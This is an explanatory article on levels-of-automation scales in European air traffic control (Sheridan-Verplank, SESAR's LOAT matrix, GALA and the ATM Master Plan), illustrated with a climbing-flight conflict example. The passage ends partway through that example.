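# Levels of automation and controller acceptance in European air traffic control: the Eurocontrol and SESAR frameworks

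## Controllers, their tools and the first scales of automation

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft safely apart and traffic orderly. In Europe, people still do most of this work, helped by computers that track aircraft, predict their paths and raise warnings. European aviation bodies have spent decades planning how to automate more of it. They express those plans in levels of automation, which grade how much of a task, or of a whole system's work, the machine does. Some of the scales come from SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme. In 2000 Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental air traffic organisation, began a project called SHAPE to study whether controllers trust automation and can work with it. Understanding the scales and SHAPE requires a fair amount of knowledge about what a controller does.

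### One flight through a sector

A controller is a licensed person who keeps aircraft apart and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions to, for example, change altitude or route. The crew of a departing airliner talks first to a tower controller, then to approach and area control as the aircraft climbs, and often to an upper area centre near cruising height. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and the crew changes radio frequency at every boundary.

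Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. De Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), presents flowcharts of how controllers there think, based on earlier literature and on watching two of them at work for two hours each. When ten Maastricht controllers later worked through test scenarios, the individual steps in the flowcharts were hard to time because experts skip some and do others in parallel.

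Two controllers run each sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has final authority, while the coordinating controller (usually called the planning controller elsewhere) makes arrangements with neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic. In one of de Rooij's scenarios, a flight cruising at 32,000 feet has to leave the sector at 34,000 feet. Before it can climb, a controller has to check that the climb would not create a conflict with another aircraft. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict is a predicted breach of both limits at once.

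Controllers look for conflicts pair by pair, starting with altitude because it is the quickest to check. The label beside each aircraft on the radar screen shows its present and cleared altitude, so the controller can rule out pairs that will never share or cross a level. The controller then checks direction. Aircraft on diverging tracks will not conflict unless one of them turns. Converging tracks are harder to judge when they meet at a shallow angle than when they cross at right angles. If altitude and direction don't rule out a conflict, the controller compares speeds to see whether the two aircraft will reach the same place at the same time. A tool called VERA can help with this by projecting the tracks of two selected flights forward to show how close they will come and when. VERA ignores altitude, so the controller has to take it into account. In the scenario, the other aircraft are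 at 35,000 feet, 31,000 feet and 29,000 feet, and the lowest is due to descend, so the climb is safe.

Then another aircraft appears, passing 34,900 feet on its way down to 34,000, and the climb is no longer safe.

Controllers first decide whether to act on a conflict yet. Conflicts that are still far off sometimes disappear because of wind or because another clearance moves one of the aircraft, so controllers may wait. Under heavy workload they tend to act at once, since a solved conflict needs less watching. Most conflicts are routine, and controllers solve them with answers they remember; only unusual ones require a new solution. Speed changes are rare at high altitude, where aircraft have little room to vary their speed. A change of heading works but usually needs a second clearance to bring the flight back to its route. In this case a change of level is enough, and the controller has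 the climbing flight level off at 33,000 feet.

The controller enters that level in a menu on the aircraft's label and sends the clearance by voice or data link. While the controller monitors the flight, markings in the label show if the crew has selected the wrong level, is not climbing as instructed or has strayed from the route. The controller checks the flight again later and clears the aircraft to finish its climb once the other aircraft is out of the way.

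### What machines already do

Machines support all of these steps, but very unevenly. The computer gathers radar data and flight plans and combines them into one labelled picture. It also looks for conflicts over more than one time horizon.

Short-term conflict alert is the last line of defence on the ground. It typically projects radar tracks one or two minutes ahead, according to the entry *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, and warns of an imminent breach of separation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs the SESAR programme, expects controllers to assess the alert immediately and take appropriate action. De Rooij notes that controllers at Maastricht have mostly begun to solve the problem by then, or they find the alert premature, as when a fast-climbing aircraft triggers it but will level off well below the other aircraft.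 The European ATM Master Plan, the EU's roadmap for modernising air traffic management, requires training before first use so that controllers trust the alert appropriately, which includes knowing when it works less well.

Medium-term conflict detection is a planning tool that compares flight plans and clearances up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead. The planning controller decides whether to watch a predicted conflict or act on it. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they look. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that the usual versions produce false alarms or miss real conflicts because they treat each predicted path as certain, although wind, speed and pilots' reaction times vary.

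An arrival manager calculates the best landing order and times for aircraft at a busy airport and shows controllers advisories for achieving them. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes extended versions that reach up to 200 nautical miles from the airport. An en-route controller in another centre, perhaps in another country, may therefore receive a request to slow a flight long before its descent.

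Controller-pilot data link carries clearances and replies as text between the controller's screen and the cockpit. A controller can talk to one aircraft while messages go to several others. However, data link is slower than voice, and international guidance excludes its use for urgent instructions. Pilots also cannot overhear instructions sent to other crews by data link.

None of the tools on this list solves a conflict. Researchers have written many algorithms that can, but nobody has been able to prove that their solutions are always safe, which makes certification very difficult. De Rooij reported in 2025 that none was in operational service. The closest tool at Maastricht is the clearance menu, which marks any heading or level that would lead to a loss of separation within the next two minutes, and the controller chooses from the rest.

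This division of labour has some merit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American study, listed controllers' weak points, including detecting rare, unexpected events, projecting complex paths through space and time, and relying on working memory. Controllers can be very good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. Conflict detection tools help with the weak points and leave the problem-solving to controllers.

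### Who can research, plan, operate or regulate

Eurocontrol has the widest range of roles. It does research, helps plan and manage traffic flows across the continent, and runs its own control centre at Maastricht. That centre launched what the aviation journalist David Learmount described as the world's first operational controller-pilot data link, at first only for messages not critical to safety. Eurocontrol also writes technical specifications and guidelines, including guidelines for short-term conflict alert. These influence the centres that use them, but Eurocontrol does not make EU law.

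The SESAR Joint Undertaking brings together the EU, Eurocontrol and industry. It funds and steers research projects and maintains the Master Plan, but it cannot operate or regulate air traffic control. When a project succeeds, manufacturers and control centres have to put the result into service, as they did with extended arrival management for Heathrow, Copenhagen and Munich.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is the regulator of the three. It prepares safety rules, which the European Commission adopts, and certifies products and organisations, but it controls no traffic. The rules for data link (usually abbreviated CPDLC), for example, are in a 2009 Commission regulation. EASA's *Airspace Usage requirements* explains that the regulation applies to general air traffic flying under instrument rules above 28,500 feet in the airspace it lists. Eurocontrol's *Recommended Practices for CPDLC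 in Europe* (2026) gives crews everyday advice. A level of automation named in the Master Plan is therefore a planning goal, and permission to run a system at that level has to come from elsewhere.

### Ten levels, from under the sea

The idea of grading automation began outside aviation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people on the surface could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of the job a computer might take over. They graded automation on a scale of ten levels, paraphrased here.

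| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, then hands the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person is free to ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
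| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person early enough to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own criteria call for it |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports on its own criteria |

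The levels differ almost entirely in who chooses the action and who can stop it. From level 7 upwards these no longer change and only the reporting varies, until level 10, where the system also chooses whether to act at all. The scale assumes that somebody already knows what the situation is, so De Rooij describes it as a scale of a system's output, which is choosing an option and carrying it out, rather than the input that comes before.

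This is a serious gap for air traffic control. A controller with only a bare radar picture does a very different job from one with labelled tracks, medium-term conflict detection and a two-minute alarm. Yet both have to think of their own solutions, so neither gets past level 1. They may not even reach it, because level 1 assumes that a computer carries out the decision, as with a robot arm. A controller gives the clearance by radio to a pilot, who carries it out.

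Another problem with the scale is that few real systems sit at either end. In *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an article drawing on SESAR work to classify automated tools, Save (2014) observes that fully manual tasks are about as rare in complex transport systems as fully automated ones. Even a driverless metro has people monitoring it from a control room, and it depends on platform doors and a protected track to keep out hazards, barriers that air traffic does not have.

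### Four stages instead of one ladder

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the scale to the work that precedes a decision. They divided a task into four stages modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

For the climbing flight, acquisition means having both aircraft on the screen with their positions, levels and routes. Analysis means predicting that they will come too close at 34,000 feet. The decision is to stop the climb at 33,000 feet, and the action is to send that clearance to the cockpit. Grading each stage separately shows differences that a single number would hide. The sector is highly automated in acquisition, well supported in analysis and close to manual in decision. In the action stage, the controller starts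 a data link message and the machine delivers it.

People often regard cockpits as far more automated than control rooms, and de Rooij too calls automation in air traffic control relatively sparse beside that of an airliner's flight deck. Save considers this only partly true, because automation tends to support different stages of work in each. Among the functions that the SESAR project examined, ground tools mostly acquired and analysed information, while aircraft systems such as the autopilot and automatic braking mostly carried out actions. Pilots' work involves more execution to begin with, and controllers' work more monitoring, planning and communicating. Automation is also easier to recognise when it replaces manual control than when it improves a prediction. Some difference remains, though, because the ground tools for deciding were less mature and gave weaker support than their airborne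 counterparts.

The boundaries between stages can blur. Maastricht's clearance menu predicts conflicts, which is analysis, but it also marks the unsafe levels, which narrows the choice and is therefore part of deciding. De Rooij recounts that Wickens himself suggested in 2018 that the first two stages could merge into "situation assessment" and the last two into "choose and execute". In air traffic control, the second merger would obscure the difference between choosing a level and delivering it. A controller who chooses a level and lets the data link deliver it has automated only the delivery. SESAR's taxonomy, the LOAT matrix, keeps all four stages.

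### Consent, exception and who answers for the result

The step from level 5 to level 6 of the 1978 scale is large. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person approves, called management by consent, while at level 6 it acts unless a person intervenes, called management by exception. Both terms go back to Charles Billings's work on aviation automation in the 1990s.

De Rooij discusses management by consent and management by exception as possible ways of resolving a conflict. Under consent, the computer would propose that the climbing flight stop at 33,000 feet and send the clearance once the controller accepted. Under exception, it would display the same proposal and send the clearance after a fixed time unless the controller rejected it. The result is the same if the controller agrees promptly. But if the controller is busy elsewhere and doesn't read the proposal, the conflict remains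 unsolved under consent, while under exception the computer sends the clearance anyway.

Advice differs from both because it has no effect until the controller acts on it. Arrival managers mostly work this way. Save writes that in most cases they give a reference that the controller may follow or not, depending on circumstances. A controller may not simply disregard a short-term conflict alert, but the alert has no power to move an aircraft either. Authority is the power to decide on an action and have it carried out. Under management by consent, a machine can execute actions but has no authority, since each action needs a person's approval. Under management by exception, it has authority that a person can override.

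Legal responsibility, meaning who answers for the outcome, is a separate matter. In European sectors today, the executive controller largely holds both authority and responsibility. One small exception is at Maastricht, where the coordinating controller may, within limits, send a data link clearance to relieve a busy colleague, whose screen then briefly highlights the change in magenta. Handing a decision to a machine is harder. Citing a 2012 legal analysis by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, de Rooij reports that legal constraints currently rule out automated decision and execution because the executive controller remains ultimately responsible.

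Plans for higher levels of automation would separate responsibility for a flight from the decisions about it. In the shared airspace that de Rooij studied, a computer would direct some of the flights in a sector by itself, while the controller remained responsible for every flight and could take back control of any of them at any time. Until they did, controllers would be responsible for clearances that they had not chosen and might not have noticed.

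## The SESAR taxonomy: four functions, each with its own levels

The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) left designers without a scale of levels for each stage, since the ten levels from 1978 are mostly about choosing an action. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report*, SESAR project 16.05.01 aimed to find automation problems that could block parts of SESAR's future concept, and to write guidelines for dealing with them. Its team wanted to base the guidelines on tools that had worked well, but needed a common scale to compare them.

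So the project made its own scale, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT), a matrix with a separate column of levels for each of the four functions. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg presented it at a conference in Toulouse in October 2012, and their paper is in the proceedings, *Human Factors* (edited by de Waard, Brookhuis and colleagues, 2012). The LOAT is guidance for human factors specialists who help to design and test tools. The project made no direct contribution to the Master Plan or to any standard.

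### Twenty-six functions from cockpits and control rooms

The project drew on theory about how machines can support people and on a study of 26 automated functions, nine on board aircraft and 17 on the ground. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013) describes all 26 ("HP" stands for human performance). The contributors included Airbus, the electronics company Thales, Eurocontrol and the air traffic control providers of Italy, Germany and Spain.

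To be included, a function had to change how people and machines work together. A radar tracker that only updated faster would not count. The function also had to affect air traffic management and be reasonably new. The project therefore left out tools that had been used across Europe for more than ten years, such as the standard short-term conflict alert, though an advanced version of that alert qualified.

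The project graded functions rather than whole tools, because one tool can do several things at different levels of automation. ERATO, a set of en-route tools, can filter traffic, test a possible clearance, monitor flights and schedule the controller's tasks. Filtering gets a B3, monitoring a B5, and the task scheduler a B4 for analysis plus a C2 for decision support. The project had to split some of the 26 entries further, and the final table of grades has 29 rows.

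Save and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. They chose functions for which they could get documents, which companies were often reluctant to share, and only one partner came from the airborne side. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how common each level is in aviation. The 26 functions also helped to shape the taxonomy, so its fit with them is only weak evidence that it would fit other tools.

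### The matrix

The table paraphrases the definitions. The letters stand for the functions and the numbers for the levels, so "C2" means level 2 of choosing an action.

| Level | A: Acquiring information | B: Analysing information | C: Choosing an action | D: Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person gathers information without tools | The person analyses it mentally | The person thinks of the options and chooses | The person does everything by hand |
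| 1 | The person uses paper or other non-digital aids | The person uses paper or other non-digital aids | The person uses paper or other non-digital aids | The person uses mechanical tools without software |
| 2 | The system helps to gather information; the person filters it | The system helps with the analysis on request | The system proposes options; the person may choose one or think of another | The system does part of the action or guides it; the person starts and controls each step |
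| 3 | The system also helps to combine and filter information, using the person's settings | As B2, and the system raises an alert if the result needs attention | The system proposes options; the person must choose one or ask for new ones | The person starts a sequence and the system performs it; the person can change or stop it |
| 4 | The system filters by criteria that designers set and the person can see | The system analyses by parameters the person set beforehand, and raises alerts | The system decides and informs the person | The person starts a sequence and the system performs it; the person can stop it |
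| 5 | As A4, but the person cannot see the criteria | The system analyses by parameters that designers set, and raises alerts | The system decides and informs the person only on request | The system starts and performs a sequence; the person can change or stop it |
| 6 | | | The system decides without informing the person | The system starts and performs a sequence; the person can stop it |
| 7 | | | | The system starts and performs a sequence; the person can monitor only part of it and has few chances to stop it |
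| 8 | | | | The system starts and performs a sequence; the person can neither monitor nor stop it before the end |

The columns have six, six, seven and nine levels. Some sources, such as *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, give five, five, six and eight for the same matrix because they leave out level 0, where there is no support. Level 1 covers aids such as the paper strips on which controllers compare flights and plan ahead. Save and colleagues count only level 2 and above as real automation.

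Columns C and D have more levels because the project needed them to distinguish the cases there. The columns also overlap a little. Save and colleagues name C4 and D2 as levels that can relate to each other.

### Why the top of columns A and B is still "support"

The highest levels in the first two columns are called "full automation support of information acquisition" and "full automation support of information analysis". The names are odd because "full automation" suggests that the person is no longer involved, while "support" suggests that they still are.

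In column A, the controller filters the information at A2. At A3 the system filters it according to the controller's settings, and at A4 according to criteria set by the designers. At A5 the controller can no longer see those criteria. The levels in column B progress similarly, from analysis on request to analysis that runs automatically on the designers' parameters. Even at the highest levels, both columns cover only the production of information, such as a picture, a comparison or a warning, and someone still has to choose what to do about it. The advanced short-term conflict alert, for example, has the top grades in both columns, A5 and B5, but no grade in C or D.

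A5 can still cause harm. If a tool hides a pair of aircraft because of a rule the controller can't see, the controller has no prompt to look at that pair. The designers have then influenced the decision even though the machine has no authority over it, and the LOAT reflects this only in the small difference between A4 and A5.

The word "support" also fits less well when the next step is automatic too. An airliner's collision-avoidance system is rated B5 for analysis, but the same system then uses the result to make the decision.

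### Where authority passes to the machine

In column C, the choice passes from the controller to the system between C3 and C4. At C2 the system proposes and the controller is free to do something else. At C3 the controller can only pick from the system's list or ask for another, but still makes the choice. At C4 the system chooses. C5 and C6 differ from C4 only in giving the controller less information about the choice, much like the upper levels of the 1978 scale.

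In column D, a person has to start the action at every level up to D4, and the system starts it from D5 onwards.

One airborne function below that line keeps an aircraft a set time behind another, to within five seconds. The controller gives the instruction, and the crew selects the aircraft to follow and activates the manoeuvre. The system then adjusts speed and path without further help from the crew, who can watch and interrupt. The controller remains responsible for separation throughout. The function is graded D4 because the crew starts it. The grade depends on who starts the action and who can change or stop it, not on how important the action is, so a D4 function can fly an aircraft for much longer than a D5 function, which might do only one small thing.

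A system can cross one of the two lines without crossing the other. At C4 and D2, for example, it chooses the action and a person carries it out. Full authority requires at least C4 and D5. The LOAT requires D5 or higher only for systems at C5 and C6. This makes sense because a person can hardly carry out a decision they haven't been told about.

For the climbing flight that has to stop at 33,000 feet, management by consent would be roughly C2 with D3 or D4. Management by exception is harder to place. It is closest to C4 with D5 or D6, but the LOAT has no level at which the system announces a decision and then waits for a veto. It only has levels at which the person can interrupt an action under way. This works for a manoeuvre that an autopilot flies over many seconds, but the controller can't interrupt a data link clearance once the computer has sent it, and can only send another. A veto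 fits into the matrix only if the waiting time counts as part of the action.

Only airborne functions in the sample are past both lines. An automatic braking function for landing is graded C6 and D6. Of the ten column C grades for ground functions, nine are C2 and one is C4. Column D has only two grades for ground functions, both from a research concept for linking aircraft with ground systems: D2 for advice on when an aircraft should turn towards the final approach, and D6 for automatic negotiation between air and ground.

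### A collision-avoidance manoeuvre flown by the autopilot

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that works independently of the controller. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew if one comes too close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which directs the pilots to climb or descend at a certain rate.

Pilots used to fly this manoeuvre by hand. They had to disconnect the autopilot and the flight directors (the guidance on their displays), then raise or lower the nose until the aircraft reached the right vertical speed. This was an unfamiliar way to fly, and they had to do it while surprised and under stress. Airbus found that some crews responded badly, with large deviations from their altitude, injuries in the cabin and poor communication with air traffic control. It therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot, which can now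 fly the manoeuvre. Aircraft with this function have been in service since November 2009.

TCAS collects and analyses the same information as before, so those functions stay at A5 and B5. The decision stays at C4 because TCAS has always picked one manoeuvre and announced it without offering alternatives. Only the action level changes, from D2 to D6. Before, the system showed the pilot what vertical speed to reach, and the pilot flew the manoeuvre. Now the system starts and flies it, while the pilot can watch it and switch it off.

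The crew still monitors the manoeuvre, has to be ready to take over, talks to the controller and resumes normal flight when the danger is past. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* therefore rejects the conclusion some people drew that the pilot was out of the loop or that pilot error was no longer possible. Two levels remain above D6, and in both the crew would have less chance to intervene. But the project's assessment lists excessive trust and loss of skill among the problems the design might not solve.

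The sources give different starting levels for the manual manoeuvre, D2 in the article and D1 in the project's own form for this function. D1 is for mechanical tools without software, so D2 fits better. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but it shows that grading requires judgement even from the people who built the scale.

### Conflict detection, on request or automatic

Medium-term conflict detection can work in two ways. In the first, the controller asks the tool to check a possible clearance, such as a climb to 34,000 feet, for conflicts before giving it. One such function in the sample is rated B3 for analysis and C2 because it also helps the controller choose. In the second, the tool searches continuously on its own and alerts the controller to any conflicts it finds. A function of this kind is rated B5.

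The automatic search doesn't depend on the controller thinking to ask, and according to validation reports that the project compared, it was better in fairly simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the function on request was the better compromise. Vertical movements make an aircraft's future position harder to predict, so the automatic search produced more nuisance alerts, which made it less useful. The function on request makes the same prediction errors but interrupts the controller far less.

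Save gives no alert counts, so we can't tell how many nuisance alerts are too many. The tools in the reports may also have differed in more than their level of automation. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the right level depends on how well the machine can predict traffic in a particular piece of airspace, and so could change if predictions improve.

### Loose and exact advice for arrivals

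An arrival manager can give its advice in more or less detail. In one version, a flight's label shows "G" if the aircraft needs to gain two minutes or more and "LL" if it needs to lose six minutes or more, and the controller decides how to achieve this. The other version displays a precise ground speed, such as 286 knots, and the time to begin the descent.

Both versions belong in column C, and the exact one is at a higher level. Save doesn't give their codes. For comparison, the sample's German arrival manager is at C2, and its tool for recommending speeds and routes is at C4, the only ground function that high.

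In the tests, controllers preferred the loose advice, although the exact advice, if strictly followed, would in principle produce a more orderly and stable stream of arrivals. Terrain and local airspace layout often ruled out a continuous descent, the most efficient profile. With the loose advice, a controller who needed to delay a flight by a few minutes could slow it down at its cruising level, or start the descent early and bring it down in steps. Either way, the flight met its target and the controller had used the tool. With the exact advice, a controller who couldn't follow the instructions precisely had to ignore them.

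This is a different problem from the nuisance alerts. The prediction may have been good, but the system prescribed a particular solution when the controllers needed room to find their own. Save concludes that a lower level of automation may be better than none, because a control centre that considers only the version prescribing an exact solution may end up with advice that nobody follows.

The comparison also shows an ambiguity at C4. TCAS and the speed and route advisor have the same grade because each presents a single answer. But pilots have to respond to a resolution advisory at once, while a controller can decline a recommended speed. The LOAT defines C4 as the system deciding, which for the advisor can mean only that it didn't show any alternatives. The operating rules are therefore needed, as well as the grade, to determine who has authority.

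### Categories or a ladder

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in Technology and Society in 2020 that numbering levels of automation encourages people to pursue the higher ones. They were criticizing the scale for self-driving cars from SAE, an engineering society, which runs from level 0 to level 5. They argue that it encourages a belief that automation rises in a straight line, replaces people as it goes and ought to continue until nobody is left. SAE tried to prevent this in the 2018 edition of the standard by calling the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are categories and that a higher number does not mean better, more sophisticated or later. Stayton and Stilgoe doubt that such a note can overcome people's intuitions about numbers.

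Stayton and Stilgoe also object that the levels leave out the surroundings. Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow both counted as level 4, though they have little in common. Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over, may also be harder to engineer than level 4. Stayton and Stilgoe would prefer descriptions of the conditions under which a system can operate.

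Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes an American report on several airlines that had taught their crews a strict hierarchy of cockpit automation. The airlines gave it up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in various combinations that don't form a single order.

The criticism of the driving levels applies to the LOAT only by analogy, and the LOAT avoids part of it. It grades functions separately, so it can describe a mixture like the airlines'. The forms the project filled in for each function also record the phase of flight, the people involved and whether the situation is normal or an emergency. And the project's own findings contradict the idea that higher levels are better.

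An arrow beside the matrix reads "increasing automation", but the person's control doesn't decrease steadily from level to level. At D4 the person starts the action and can stop it, but can't change it. At D5 the system starts the action, and the person can change or stop it. Going from D4 to D5 therefore removes the person's control over starting the action but adds the ability to change it. The steps are also very unequal, since D5 moves the start of the action to the machine, whereas D6 only removes the option to change it. It would make no sense to average a tool's grades, or to treat a rise from D5 to D6 as the same amount of progress as a rise from D4 to D5.

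Separate columns also have a drawback, which is the number of combinations they allow. Even without the forbidden combinations at C5 and C6, the matrix allows 1,908 different sets of four grades. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that multiplying hierarchies in this way could produce descriptions of one unique situation after another, with no general predictions for designers to use.

### Can a level predict how people will perform?

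Designers would like to look up a level of automation and predict its effect on workload, awareness and errors. David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on such scales for decades, examined this idea in a 2018 paper. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) states its conclusion that researchers need descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, from which they could build more detailed frameworks.

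Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail wouldn't help. Of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis that had found fairly regular effects of automation, they counted only four with participants other than students. One of the four used military staff on a task outside their expertise. Another tested en-route controllers in a medium-fidelity simulator and found no relation between the degree of automation and workload or awareness. Nor did it find one with performance on the main or secondary task, either in routine work or after a return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict behaviour in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see very little evidence that the levels do so in complex work. With 65 years of research already done, they suspect that the concept is at fault.

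Jamieson and Skraaning conclude more than their evidence supports. The method behind those figures ranks results by whether their differences are statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily produce a zero even when the effect is real. They have doubts about the method themselves. A few studies with zeros can show that nobody has established a prediction for complex work, but they cannot rule out that one is possible.

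As they report it, Kaber defends the levels as handy and says researchers have nothing better to offer designers yet. Christopher Wickens, who developed the four-stage model with two colleagues, gives a more technical answer in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that a trade-off model of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others. In this model, more automation tends to improve routine performance but makes it harder for people to cope when the automation fails. This is a much weaker claim than a table of predictions, because designers can use it to predict the direction of the effects but have to find their size by testing.

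Most of this is not a serious problem for the LOAT, because it is mainly a way to describe tools. It becomes one when someone uses a grade to predict whether a tool will suit a given context. Save and colleagues hope to generalise from their examples to the contexts in which a level is feasible and fit for purpose. But the grades B3 and B5 could not have shown which kind of conflict detection would suit busy vertical traffic. The project learned that from validation reports, and the grades helped describe the result.

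Jamieson and Skraaning also found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation for some of their design questions. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had to ask which crew member should deal with the machine and whether the others should be able to follow the exchange. The same questions arise in a European sector, which has two controllers. The LOAT definitions refer only to "the human", so an alert has the same level whether it appears on the executive controller's screen, the coordinating controller's or both.

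### When the division of work keeps changing

Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, list five weaknesses of existing scales. One is that a level describes how work is divided at a single moment, although some divisions change over time. They also argue that some scales omit whole functions, that even experts can find it hard to assign a level, and that automation can create unplanned tasks such as supervision. Finally, they say the scales focus on whether a person or a machine does the job when they should address how the two can work together.

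The same team, from Airbus Defence and Space, proposes GALA as a replacement for the LOAT. GALA keeps the four functions but gives each one six levels, from 0 to 5, whose general meaning is the same across all four functions. At level 3, for instance, a person always supervises an automated function. For decisions, the system preselects an option and allows adequate time for a veto, a level the LOAT lacks. A decision tree helps with the grading. The codes of the two schemes look alike but are not interchangeable. D4 in the LOAT means that a person starts the action, while in GALA either the person or the system may start it.

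GALA again uses an arrival manager to show how the allocation can change. In normal traffic it might be at A3, B5, C2 and D0, with the controller approving a suggested delay and giving the instructions. As traffic grows, the decision could move to C3 and the action to D4. The system would then preselect instructions, which the controller could veto, and send aircraft their arrival times. Either the system or the controller might make the switch.

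This describes two states clearly but gives less detail about the transition between them, such as what triggers it or how a busy controller would notice that silence now counts as agreement. Ruscio and colleagues leave to future work a separate scheme for changing allocation, and as of 2024 they had not yet validated the framework itself. Their case for having such frameworks at all is more persuasive. Designers have to know what a person and a machine are each doing before they can ask how the two depend on each other.

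The LOAT can handle a simple change in automation by giving a function more than one level. The automatic TCAS manoeuvre is at D6 when the autopilot is on and at D2 when the pilot switches it off. The matrix is harder to apply to the shared airspace that de Rooij studied. Choosing an action would be at C4 or above for flights the computer directs and at C2 or below for flights the controller directs, and a flight could switch groups at any time. The LOAT could assign a level to each group, but it has no column for which flights belong to which group.

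## The Master Plan scale: who decides at each level

The LOAT grades one function of one tool at a time, which suits a specialist comparing two arrival managers. The Master Plan is for executives in public bodies and companies who have to decide what to pay for and by when, according to *Why this update and what are the key changes?* by SESAR 3 JU, the current form of the SESAR Joint Undertaking. A target of "B5, C4 and D6" for each of several dozen tools would be of little use to these executives, so the Master Plan has a simpler scale, with one number for the whole air traffic system.

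The current version, in SESAR 3 JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), keeps the LOAT's four functions under slightly different names: perception, analysis, decision and execution. But each level is a fixed combination of the four, so a system can be described in only five ways, compared with well over a thousand in the LOAT.

The same number can mean different things on the two scales. Level 0 in the LOAT means a person works without any tools, but at level 0 in the Master Plan the computer already gathers data, analyses it and prepares it for the controller. A sector with labelled tracks, medium-term conflict detection and a short-term alert is still at level 0 on the Master Plan scale, because the controller thinks of every solution.

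A single level for the whole system also doesn't show which tools are more automated than the rest. Arrival managers already propose landing times, which fits level 1 of the Master Plan scale, where a computer offers options. Yet SESAR 3 JU expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 in 2030. The system-wide level must therefore describe something like the usual way of working. The automation roadmap has no rule for calculating it, so it is unclear whether Europe would reach level 2 when the first control centre does, when most do or when the last one does.

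A level also does not measure how advanced the technology is. SESAR 3 JU expects simple tasks to reach high levels of automation without artificial intelligence, and complex tasks to need it.

### The 2020 and 2025 editions

The 2020 edition of the Master Plan had six levels and the 2025 edition has five. Both refer to a "human operator", which in a sector means the controller.

| Level | 2020 edition | 2025: who proposes | 2025: who decides | 2025: who executes | 2025: who can override |
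|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low automation: the computer helps to gather and analyse information | Controller | Controller | Controller, with or without help | There is no machine decision to override |
| 1 | Decision support: the computer also helps to choose actions in some tasks | Computer, with several options or a range of safe solutions | Controller | Controller, with or without help | There is no machine decision to override |
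| 2 | Task execution support: the computer helps with all four functions in some tasks, but the controller starts every action | Computer, with one best solution | Controller, who accepts it or finds another | Computer, when the action is due and if it is safe | Controller, by choosing another solution |
| 3 | Conditional automation: the computer helps with all four functions in most tasks and can start some actions | Computer | Computer | Computer, when the action is due and if it is safe | Controller |
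| 4 | High automation: the computer helps with all four functions in all tasks and can start most actions | Computer | Computer, within a predefined scope | Computer, silently | Controller, but any intervention returns the system to level 3 |
| 5 | Full automation: the computer does everything in all conditions, with no human operator | No such level | | | |

Above level 1, the 2020 definitions distinguished the levels mostly by how many tasks the computer helped with (some, then most, then all) and how many actions it could start (none, then some, then most). The definitions did not specify what the controller could do about an action the computer had started. A system that needed the controller's approval to start "some" actions and a system that could start them without approval would both fit level 3.

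From level 2 upwards, the 2025 definitions specify whose choice the computer carries out and what the controller can do about it. Level 2 is now called "resolution support", and level 4 has changed from "high automation" to "confined automation".

At level 4 of the 2020 scale, the computer could start most actions. At level 4 of the 2025 scale, it takes every decision and implements every action, but only within a predefined scope. In effect, SESAR took "all tasks" from the 2020 level 5, dropped "all conditions" and kept a person in the system.

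That left no place for level 5. The automation roadmap gives no reason for removing it, but SESAR's Scientific Committee had already compared three automation scenarios in 2020 and advised against aiming for the fully autonomous one. SESAR 3 JU also wanted to align its strategy with EASA's work. It matches its five levels to the first five of EASA's six classes of AI system, which leaves the sixth class with no counterpart in the Master Plan.

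If Stayton and Stilgoe are right that numbered levels encourage people to pursue the highest one, removing a level may change whether the system they pursue includes a controller.

### One conflict at five levels

The climbing flight from the first section can illustrate the 2025 scale. It is cruising at 32,000 feet, and on its climb to 34,000 feet it has to level off at 33,000 for a while because of a descending aircraft.

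At level 0, the computer predicts the conflict and displays it. The controller thinks of 33,000 feet, enters it and sends the clearance.

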